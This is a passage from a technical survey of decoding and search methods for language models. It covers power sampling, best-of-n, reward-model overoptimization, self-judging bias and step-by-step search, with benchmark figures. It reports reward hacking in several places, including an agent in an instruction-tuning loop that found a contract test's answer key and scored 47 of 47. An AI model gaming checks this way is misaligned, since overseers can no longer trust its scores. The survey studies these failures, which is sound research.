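Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH500 with plain sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, which changes the weights, it solved 78.5%. The largest gain was on a set of 164 programming tasks, where Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's score rose from 21.3% with plain sampling to 58.5% at low temperature and 73.2% with power sampling. In both cases, most of the improvement came from lowering the temperature, which does not compare whole texts.

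Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. Accuracy was highest at a power of about 4 but changed little for any power above 2. This stability is consistent with Talwar and colleagues' argument that such samplers actually search for probable text.

Talwar and colleagues found that, at high powers, whether Karan and Du's sampler accepted a new version depended almost entirely on whether it was more probable than the old one. To test whether selection was enough, they built a simple search that writes 16 drafts at low temperature. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable drafts and replaces the others with copies of them.

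They compared this search with best-of-n and with Power-SMC, the sampler that extends many weighted drafts in parallel. They also fine-tuned each model to match its own power distribution closely. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but here it approximates a decoder that nobody can run exactly. Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct on MATH500, followed by the percentage correct on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

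| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline decoding | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-n, total likelihood | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Best-of-n, average per token | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
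| Best-of-n with copying | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Fine-tuned to match | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On mathematics, the simple search came within one percentage point of Power-SMC for all three models, which supports the claim that Power-SMC's gains come from selecting probable text. The evidence about Karan and Du's own sampler is less direct because Talwar and colleagues did not include it in this comparison. On GPQA, the simple search did worse than Power-SMC with all three models and worse than baseline decoding with two of them.

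The method that closely matches the power distribution performed best on both tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it scored below Power-SMC on mathematics and made almost no difference on GPQA. With Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction training, it produced the overly short outputs described earlier.

Length may also explain why two versions of ordinary best-of-n performed differently. For Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the draft with the highest total likelihood did no better on mathematics than low temperature alone, but choosing by average likelihood per token added about four points. Unlike the average, total likelihood penalises every extra token. The search with copying also avoids most of this penalty because it compares unfinished drafts of the same length. The most useful self-score here was therefore a draft's likelihood relative to its length, which differs slightly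 from what the power distribution favours.

### Escaping a plausible mistake

*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on newer models and found mixed results. With Qwen3-8B, power sampling raised accuracy on a programming benchmark from 48.1% to 53.5% but lowered it on MATH500 from 83.9% to 82.2%. Power-SMC lowered the same model's score on AIME problems from 72.7% to 65.0%.

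They think that strong sharpening traps the sampler in plausible but wrong reasoning. This is similar to snowballing, because a sampler that seldom rewrites from before an early mistake will usually replace one fluent defence of that mistake with another.

Their remedy is to run several samplers at once with different powers. Those with low powers explore widely, and neighbouring samplers can swap drafts. A swap always happens if the lower-power sampler holds the more probable draft, and only sometimes otherwise. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 88.0% on MATH500 and 78.3% on AIME problems, compared with 85.6% and 75.3% for a single sampler that generated the same number of tokens. Running the samplers side by side without swaps also gave lower scores, so the extra computation does not explain the whole gain.

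Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier implementation of power sampling. Its rewrites could shorten a draft but never lengthen it again, so any early ending became permanent. They fixed this by letting every rewrite run to the full length limit. Some of their improvement over published power sampling may therefore come from this fix, although they used the corrected method in both cases when comparing results with and without swaps.

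These results differ in emphasis from those of Talwar and colleagues, who found that a crude selection rule was nearly as good as a more elaborate sampler. Both results can hold if the hard part is finding good drafts. A simple rule can be used to choose among existing drafts, but copying the current favourites makes the search less likely to find a different line of reasoning.

### When probable text is right

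Likelihood is a self-score, so an answer selected for its likelihood is self-confirming in the sense used here, even when it is correct. Tomihari and Sato's condition that better texts tend to be more probable evidently held for these models on mathematics. It held less well on GPQA, where some of the same methods lowered accuracy.

The gain from likelihood-seeking decoding also depends on the weights. Power-SMC added 32 points on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B but only four for the instruction-trained version, which already answered 73% of the problems correctly. The weights also affect how often a model repeats itself. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3 1.5B fell into loops far more often than its teacher model. Likelihood-seeking decoders favor whatever text the weights rank highly, which may be a correct proof or a repetition of the sentence the model has just written.

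Benchmark scores cannot show how often likelihood search replaces a correct answer with a wrong one that is easier to continue. A gain of 20 points could mean that the search corrected 20% of the answers and made no right answers wrong, or that it corrected 30% and made 10% wrong. Researchers would have to find the questions that a model usually answers correctly with plain sampling but incorrectly with likelihood search. They could then check whether the wrong answers had more predictable explanations than the right ones, after controlling for length.

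## Experiments on overoptimization with reward models and self-judging

A common alternative to scoring drafts by likelihood is to use a reward model, which may supply outside information but also makes mistakes. A search over a few drafts mostly finds better answers, but as the number of drafts grows into the thousands, it finds more and more answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking when more search raises the score but lowers true quality.

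### True quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because paying people to compare enough drafts would have cost too much. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the results to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Best-of-n then returned the draft that the proxy rated highest, and the researchers treated the gold model's rating of that draft as its true quality.

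The average gain in true quality over a single draft followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, calculated from n. The number α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 4 nats, which takes about 150 drafts, the gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. Best-of-n therefore loses quality slowly after the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

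Random noise in the proxy's ratings doesn't easily explain the fall. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, noise makes quality rise more slowly than the ratings but never drop. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to drafts unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies had smaller values of β and reached higher true quality.

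The size of the generating model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold ratings. Although only two sizes were tested, this suggests that overoptimization depends more on the search and the scorer than on the generating model's weights.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% over that range. The trend held even when they randomised the labels so that about a third of them changed.

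They also proved that, in a simplified model, the gain is limited by the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more nats of search, or roughly ten times as many drafts.

### Coverage

Even on a single question, best-of-n accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of drafts grows. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts are correct, and one in 10,000 contains a trick answer, which is wrong but which the reward model rates above every correct one. All other drafts are wrong and rated below the correct ones. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer 5% of the time with one draft, 40% with 10, 98% with 100, 90% with 1,000 and 37% with 10,000. A hundred drafts almost always include a correct answer and rarely include the trick, but ten thousand usually include both, and the reward model then picks the trick.

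Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this trade-off in general. They compare a decoder with an ideal one that returns only good answers, and measure how well the base distribution covers those answers. If the ideal decoder returns text y with probability q(y) and the base distribution gives it p(y), the coverage coefficient is

$$C = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

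C is the average factor by which the ideal decoder raises the probability of an output, taken over the outputs it produces. In the example, an ideal decoder that keeps only the correct drafts, in their original proportions, makes each of them 20 times as likely, so C is 20. A lower C means better coverage.

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary drafts, with scores between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the ideal decoder by at most

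$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The term C/n shrinks because more drafts make it more likely that at least one is good. The other term grows because best-of-n can make a text up to n times as likely, so an error that hardly matters in ordinary drafts can come to dominate the output. The loss does grow this way in some specially constructed cases.

Best-of-n is close to the best possible method if n is well chosen and the ideal decoder doesn't need to make any text far more likely. Because C is an average, it can be small even when a few texts do become far more likely. Suppose 99.9% of the ideal decoder's outputs are texts whose probability it doubles, and the other 0.1% are texts it makes 1,000 times as likely. Then C is only about 3, but the largest ratio is 1,000. In some cases like this, best-of-n benefits less from a better reward model than the best possible method does.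 If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the best possible method's loss also falls by a factor of 1,000, but best-of-n's loss falls only by a factor of 100.

For questions with right and wrong answers, the two measures of coverage can be equal, as in the example where 5% of drafts are correct. The theory therefore predicts that best-of-n will do well on most benchmarks, given the right n.

### Ways to hold the search back

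The simplest remedy for overoptimization is to sample fewer candidates (a smaller n), but the right number depends on the question and on undiscovered errors in the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which overoptimization is inevitable and offers a procedure, HedgeTune, for setting how much to search.

Other remedies change how the decoder uses the scores. The table continues the example, with correct drafts scoring 1 and ordinary wrong ones scoring 0. It shows the percentage of correct outputs when the trick answer scores slightly higher than a correct one and when it scores far higher. The last three rows assume unlimited drafts.

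| Decoder | Trick scores 1.2 | Trick scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 98% | 98% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 37% | 37% |
| Soft selection, strength 10 | 98% | almost never |
| Quantilization, top 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Pessimistic selection, γ = 0.05 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Soft selection picks a draft at random, with probability proportional to e<sup>sr</sup>, where r is the draft's score and s is the strength of the selection. When the trick scores 1.2, the output is correct 88% of the time at strength 5, where ordinary wrong drafts are still sometimes picked, but only 2% of the time at strength 50. Because the weights grow exponentially, one greatly overrated draft can outweigh hundreds of correct ones. Limiting the number of drafts reduces this risk, since the trick usually won't be among them.

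Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the base distribution by score and draws at random from a top fraction of it. Drawing from the top 1% makes no text more than 100 times as likely, so the trick makes up at most 1% of the output however high it scores. Best-of-100 has the same limit, but its output beats 99.0% of ordinary drafts on average, compared with 99.5% for the quantilizer. The quantilizer needs more computation, because one has to draw perhaps 10,000 drafts, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random. The fraction also has to be large enough, since the top 0.01% in this example consists entirely of trick answers.

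The pessimistic method from Huang and colleagues multiplies each draft's base probability by

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r-\lambda}{\gamma}\right).$$

The decoder sets the threshold λ so that the probabilities add up to one, and it never returns drafts that score below λ. Above the threshold, a draft's weight grows in proportion to its score, so one huge overestimate has a limited effect. The decoder estimates λ from a batch of drafts, then goes through them, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and stops at the first acceptance. Increasing n only brings it closer to the same target distribution, so its guaranteed performance doesn't fall. But γ still needs tuning, because if the trick scores 3 and γ is 0.0001, the threshold rises to 2 and the decoder can return only the trick.

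Huang and colleagues tested this with about 20,000 drafts per prompt. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single draft, for the smallest of their four reward models (OASST) and the largest (ARMO). GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Model and test | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, pessimistic | ARMO, best-of-8,192 | ARMO, pessimistic |
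|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3 | +3.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With the same weights and the same 8,192 drafts, best-of-n made Mistral-7B a fifth less accurate on MATH with one reward model and twice as accurate with another. The pessimistic method avoided the large losses but also gave up some of the gains. The comparison favors it because Huang and colleagues tuned γ but kept n at 8,192. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n performed about as well as the pessimistic method.

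Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it holds back all unusual drafts, including good ones. They instead train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary drafts. The network makes larger errors on unusual drafts, and they subtract the size of the error from each draft's score as a penalty.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 drafts. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5%. Adding the penalty raised the peak to 82.6% and the final accuracy to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty added. Selecting the draft with the smallest penalty, without using the reward model, worked best on BigBench-Hard, where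 accuracy peaked at 22.9% and ended at 22.1%.

That last rule uses no information about which answer is right. The network learned from the generating model's drafts, so the rule favours outputs typical of that model, which makes it close to a self-score. A remedy for reward hacking can therefore make outputs more self-confirming, even when it makes them more accurate.

Soft selection gave less encouraging results in a test outside text generation. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time. The better settings raised the rate of safe task completion 8–9 percentage points above the unsteered model's 43.8%, but very soft selection lost most of this gain. No single setting was best on both of the study's measures for every type of scoring error.

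### A preference-trained model as its own reward model

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed that such a model contains an implicit reward that beam search can exploit.

The argument uses the formula given earlier for the distribution with the best average score after a charge of β per nat for moving away from the starting point. DPO trains the weights towards that distribution. If p₀ is the model before preference training and p is the model afterwards, then in the ideal case

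$$\log p(y) = \log p_0(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so searching for the most probable answer means searching for a high value of r(y)/β + log p₀(y), which combines the implicit reward with the answer's probability before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for unfinished texts, because the trained probability of a token reflects the reward that later tokens could add.

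To test this, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries of 256 posts with the ones people had preferred. Beam search with a width of five raised the win rate by 10–15% over a width of one. Wider beams lowered the win rate and made the summaries much longer, which they interpret as overoptimization of the implicit reward. A search for likely text would normally favour short summaries, so the extra length suggests that the model learned a preference for longer ones in training, though repetitive loops could also have lengthened them.

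A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found a similar effect in training with DPO and related methods. As training moves a model further from its starting point, its win rate follows the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning.

The likelihood that a preference-trained model assigns to its own answer is still a self-score, but it also reflects the preferences of the people who chose between answers for its training. When likelihood search improves a chat model's output, this may be partly because it finds the kind of answer those people liked.

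### One model as writer and judge

A model can also explicitly judge its own drafts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K without writing out its reasoning, which limited its accuracy to 21%. The same model then judged each answer without seeing a reference solution. It accepted 96% of the right answers but also 65% of the wrong ones, so 72% of all answers passed.

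These rates limit how much self-judging can help, because only 28% of the accepted answers were right. Suppose that the rates are the same for every problem and that the verdicts on different drafts are independent. Using four drafts instead of one would then raise the chance that at least one passes from 72% to 99%, but would raise the accuracy of the returned answer only from 21% to 28%. More drafts would barely change either number.

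Zhou reports the same kind of gap in programming and competition mathematics under actual best-of-n selection without training. Most of the other experiments trained the model on its own verdicts. On GSM8K, this training raised approval to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%, but it also changed the weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of search.

Judges from other model families made similar mistakes. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the same wrong answers and Gemma-3-12B accepted 76%. Qwen3-4B told right answers from wrong ones slightly better than either of them, even though it had written the answers. The judges seem to have made these mistakes mainly because the wrong answers looked plausible to any judge that hadn't solved the problem.

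Zhou nearly removed the error with a different prompt, which made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou told it to recompute the answer. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself, so much of the improvement probably came from reasoning that the writer had not been allowed to do. This check is still a self-score, because it compares two answers from one model, and it misses any mistake the model makes the same way twice.

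The danger is greatest where a model is often wrong, because the approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, its accuracy was 84%, and the gap between approval rate and accuracy was only 9 points even after training on its own judgments.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

A judge might also favour an answer because the judge itself wrote it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with answers to questions about medical images, all already known to be wrong. Six models judged their own answers and one another's, without being told which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70–90% of its own.

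*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured self-preference on medical questions by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give it, so a model doesn't count as biased just because it writes good answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human labels as the standard and found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reported that reasoning ability doesn't remove the bias, since two reasoning models also rated their own answers higher than a reference judgement did.

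Other studies did not find that judges consistently favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed almost no preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no preference among judges for their own model's output. It also cites research that found that when strong judges preferred their own answers on checkable tasks, those answers were usually correct.

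Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-preference. A model may accept its own wrong answer because it makes the same factual error when judging as when writing, without recognising the text as its own. It may also favour familiar text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If so, a model's prompted verdict partly reflects the likelihood it assigns to the text, and combining the two adds less independent information than it seems to.

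Models may also prefer their own outputs partly because they recognise them. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words with synonyms to make authorship harder to recognise, and self-preference fell. When they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly, self-preference returned. A shared belief about the content could explain this, since it would survive a change of style, but the result doesn't prove that it was the cause.

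In best-of-n, a model's bias toward its own writing affects which draft wins only if the bias differs between drafts. If the model adds one point to everything it writes, the search returns the same draft and reports a score one point too high. Such a bias changes the output only when the model's drafts are compared with drafts from another source, or when a program uses the score to decide whether to stop. A preference for the model's most familiar drafts, or for its usual mistakes, does change which draft wins.

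Overall agreement with people can therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge picks the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge choose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and it gave tied scores to two thirds of the pairs. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare them directly instead of scoring each alone raised this share from 21% to 61%.

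### Repeated refinement

In repeated refinement, a model revises a draft, a judge scores the revision, and the next round starts from the result. Selection effects can multiply across rounds. If each of five rounds keeps the best of four revisions, a particular final text can become up to 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely as it would be without selection, although the model writes only 20 revisions. Zhou notes that Pan and colleagues had already observed inflated scores in 2024 when one model both wrote and judged in such a loop.

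*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes failures in loops that improve an agent's instructions, though the judge and the writer may have been different models. The score rose after one edit that matched the judge's phrasing but added nothing of substance. Checking against fixed answers didn't prevent cheating either. In a test on contracts, the agent found the answer key and scored 47 out of 47, while the same instructions scored 68% in a sandbox without tools.

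The developers had tuned the judge until it agreed with people on 80% of a sample of 15 cases, but it agreed on only 52% of the full set of 54. Anyone who had checked only the sample would have trusted the judge to guide far more search than it reliably could.

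## Experiments on step-by-step search with self-scores and outside scores

A scorer that judges finished answers can only choose among texts the model has already written. In a step-by-step search, the scorer also determines which unfinished texts the model continues, so one wrong score early on can rule out every correct answer. Several researchers have measured how much the results of such searches depend on the scorer by changing it while keeping the generating model and the search the same.

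### Where the scores enter

*Tree of Thoughts* applied the usual loop of proposing, rating and pruning steps to the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Given a different prompt, GPT-4 then rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24. It rated each candidate three times, and the search kept the best five candidates at each of the three steps. The search solved 74% of 100 hard games. A single chain of reasoning solved 4%, and when GPT-4 produced 100 chains per game, at least one was correct in 49% of the games.

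The ratings are self-scores, but they involve extra work. GPT-4 could try a quick sum, or notice that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. The experiment also swapped GPT-4 for the weaker GPT-3.5 in each role, with these success rates:

| | GPT-4 rates | GPT-3.5 rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

Changing only the scorer moved the result by 10 to 12 points, and changing only the proposer moved it by 43 to 45 points. For GPT-4, the outside score was worse than the self-score because it came from a weaker model.

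Self-scoring can also make a search discard correct answers. In small crosswords, GPT-4 rated some positions as impossible because it did not recognise an obsolete word, such as "agend", and the search abandoned them. Without this pruning, the search found the full solution in four of 20 games, three of which the pruned search could not solve within 100 steps. Pruning still helped overall, since the search without it returned only one of those four solutions and filled in fewer words correctly (41.5% against 60%).

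*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) combined two self-scores. One is the probability that the model assigns to a step. The other is the probability that the model picks the option for "correct" in a multiple-choice question about the step. The search multiplies the square roots of the two scores over all the steps so far. With OpenAI's Codex, this raised accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.2%. One score alone gave 74.5% and the other 77.1%, but the paper's formula and text are inconsistent about which was which. The search used about 90 times as many tokens as a single solution, and majority voting did equally well with about a quarter of the search's tokens.

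The two self-scores separated right from wrong solutions well in arithmetic but hardly at all on general-knowledge questions. One question was whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The reference answer is yes, since Freya was a goddess of both war and love. The model gave high confidence to a firmly worded solution that gave the answer no because Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek. It gave lower confidence to a correct solution that used phrases like "it seems", so a search guided by this score would favour the wrong solution.

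Many systems mix several self-scores. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), the tree search RAP can use the likelihood of a step, the model's confidence in the result and its own evaluation, along with a task-specific reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule by which Monte Carlo tree search adds extra weight for steps that the model finds probable. The search explores the step a with the highest value of

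$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

where Q(a) is the average rating of what followed the step, P(a) is the step's probability under the model, N(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total for all the alternatives, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose c is 1. One step has an average rating of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and 11 visits. Another has a rating of 0.6, a probability of 0.1 and five visits. The totals are 0.70 and 0.67, so the search goes back to the step with the lower rating because the model finds it more likely. The effect fades as visits accumulate, but a language-model search can seldom afford many visits.

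### Why the best noisy score is too high

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) analysed a search that repeatedly picks the highest of many unreliable scores. Suppose there are n candidates for the next step, and the one correct candidate has a true quality Δ higher than the others. The scorer adds to each candidate's true quality a random error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

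The chance of an error above t standard deviations shrinks roughly like e<sup>−t²/2</sup>. Among the n − 1 wrong candidates, the expected number with an error that large is therefore about (n − 1)e<sup>−t²/2</sup>, which falls to one when t is √(2 ln(n − 1)). So the luckiest wrong candidate scores about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) more than it deserves. The correct candidate gets only one draw, and its error is zero on average. It stays ahead of the luckiest wrong one, on average, if

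$$\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}, \quad\text{or}\quad n < 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Dalal and colleagues call the limit on the right the largest useful pool. In their search, a beam of width k extends each of its k unfinished solutions in k ways, which makes k² candidates. If Δ is half of σ, the limit is 1 + e<sup>0.125</sup>, or about 2.1 candidates. A width of two needs four, so the largest useful width is one, which means no search. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the limit is about 16.1 and the largest useful width is four. At three times σ, the limit is 91 and the largest useful width is nine, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger search.

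The formula is conservative for two reasons. It overstates the inflation in small pools, giving 2.33σ for the largest of 15 normal errors when the average is 1.74σ. The search also keeps k candidates at each step, so the correct one survives unless at least k others score higher.

Dalal and colleagues' assumptions don't support their expectation that search beyond the limit makes results worse. In a pool of 16 candidates with one correct, a random pick is right 6% of the time. Picking the highest score is right 14% of the time when Δ/σ is 0.5 and 70% when it is 2.33. The poorer scorer more than doubles the chance of success even though the pool is far past its limit. If a fixed share of candidates is correct, a larger pool even makes the top-scoring one more likely to be correct. Independent noise of this kind can make search nearly useless, but it can't make search less accurate than plain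 sampling. That happens only if the scorer's errors systematically favour wrong answers, as when reward models overrate whole answers of an unfamiliar kind.

### The same search with two scorers

The experiment used 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered them at search widths of one to four. At width one, the model generated a single sample per step at temperature 0.7, so there was no selection.

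One scorer was the generating model's own perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model, averaged per token over the question and the solution so far. The other was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. The models and search method were the same for both scorers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

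| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

When perplexity guided the wider search, Qwen's score did not change, Llama's fell by 5.4 points and Mistral's fell by 3.9. With the reward model as the guide, Qwen gained 3.4 points, Llama 6.2 and Mistral 8.9. The reward model helped Mistral even though it was built from a Mistral model.

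The losses are less certain than the gains. Assuming the runs are independent, the losses for Llama and Mistral are about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors, while each of the three gains is about two. The evidence is stronger that perplexity didn't help than that it did harm.

Dalal and colleagues also looked at individual choices in high-school biology, where Mistral's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.7% at width four. In one case, the search rejected the path to the correct answer because its score was 0.009 lower than that of a path to a wrong one. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the scores of the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1, which they interpret as nearly random selection. The gaps could also be small because each score is an average over the whole text. If a step adds 40 tokens to a text of 400, a difference of half a nat per token within that step changes the average by less than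 0.05.

They also examined 25 questions that the model got right at width one and wrong at width four. The wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores. This is consistent with perplexity misleading the search, but a search for low perplexity should find better-scoring text whether or not the text is correct. Comparing these questions with those the model got wrong at width one and right at width four would be more informative.

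The experiment does not test the formula itself, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the accuracy results that the useful width was one for perplexity and at least four for the reward model. The experiment also did not reach the reward model's predicted turning point, because at width four each repetition of a single subject took about a week on one GPU. It used models from 2024 and only one reward model, one temperature and one self-score.

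### Looking ahead with the model's own probabilities

In other experiments, search with the model's own probabilities helped. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced Predictive-Decoding in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*. The method samples several continuations of up to six steps before it commits to a step. It gives each continuation a weight that rises with its probability under the model, picks one at random according to the weights, keeps only its first step, and repeats the process from there.

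With Llama-3-8B, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.3% to 78.5%, and on the programming test HumanEval from 44.3% to 57.3%. Longer lookahead helped more on HumanEval, where looking one step ahead gave only 45.1%. But with the 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder, accuracy on another programming test fell from 38.6% to 34.0%.

Ma and colleagues argue that a model often fails to detect a mistake as it makes it. In GSM8K solutions, Llama-3 gave the first wrong step about the same score as correct steps, and the scores fell only a few steps later. A score that includes those later steps (lookahead) can penalize the mistake, whereas Dalal's perplexity score covers only what the model has written so far. Ma and colleagues' own measurements only partly support this argument. With lookahead, the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and human ratings on household tasks rose from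 0.13 to 0.29, but for Llama-3 on GSM8K the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

Looking ahead in this way also favours steps whose consequences are easy to predict, like the answer B in the twelve-text example. Accuracy rose on these tests, so such steps must have been right more often than the alternatives. Ma and colleagues also measured how often the usual step-by-step choice misses a more probable text, by comparing Llama-3's ordinary solutions with ones found by beam search and Predictive-Decoding. The search found a text whose probability was higher by more than 0.01 for 63% of GSM8K problems (77% of those the model got wrong and 57% of those it got right). Likelihood search and ordinary decoding therefore often favour different texts in a real model. These figures don't measure how often the more probable text gave a different answer.

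Lookahead can't fully explain the difference from Dalal's results, because ordinary beam search over tokens did about as well on GSM8K (78.4%) at roughly three times the computation. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, also found that ordinary beam search helped. On 500 competition problems, a beam of 64 raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct from 45.8% under greedy decoding to 53.0%, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 70.4% to 75.2%.

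These searches differ from Dalal's in several ways. They rank texts by probability, whereas Dalal's uses an average that includes the question. Most of the successful tests were in mathematics and programming, where a text's probability had already proved to be a good guide, while most of Dalal's subjects were not mathematical. The subject can't explain everything, because Predictive-Decoding also raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-70B on simulated household tasks from 19.4% to 44.0%. In Ma's mathematics tests, the model also wrote short Python programs to do the arithmetic. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

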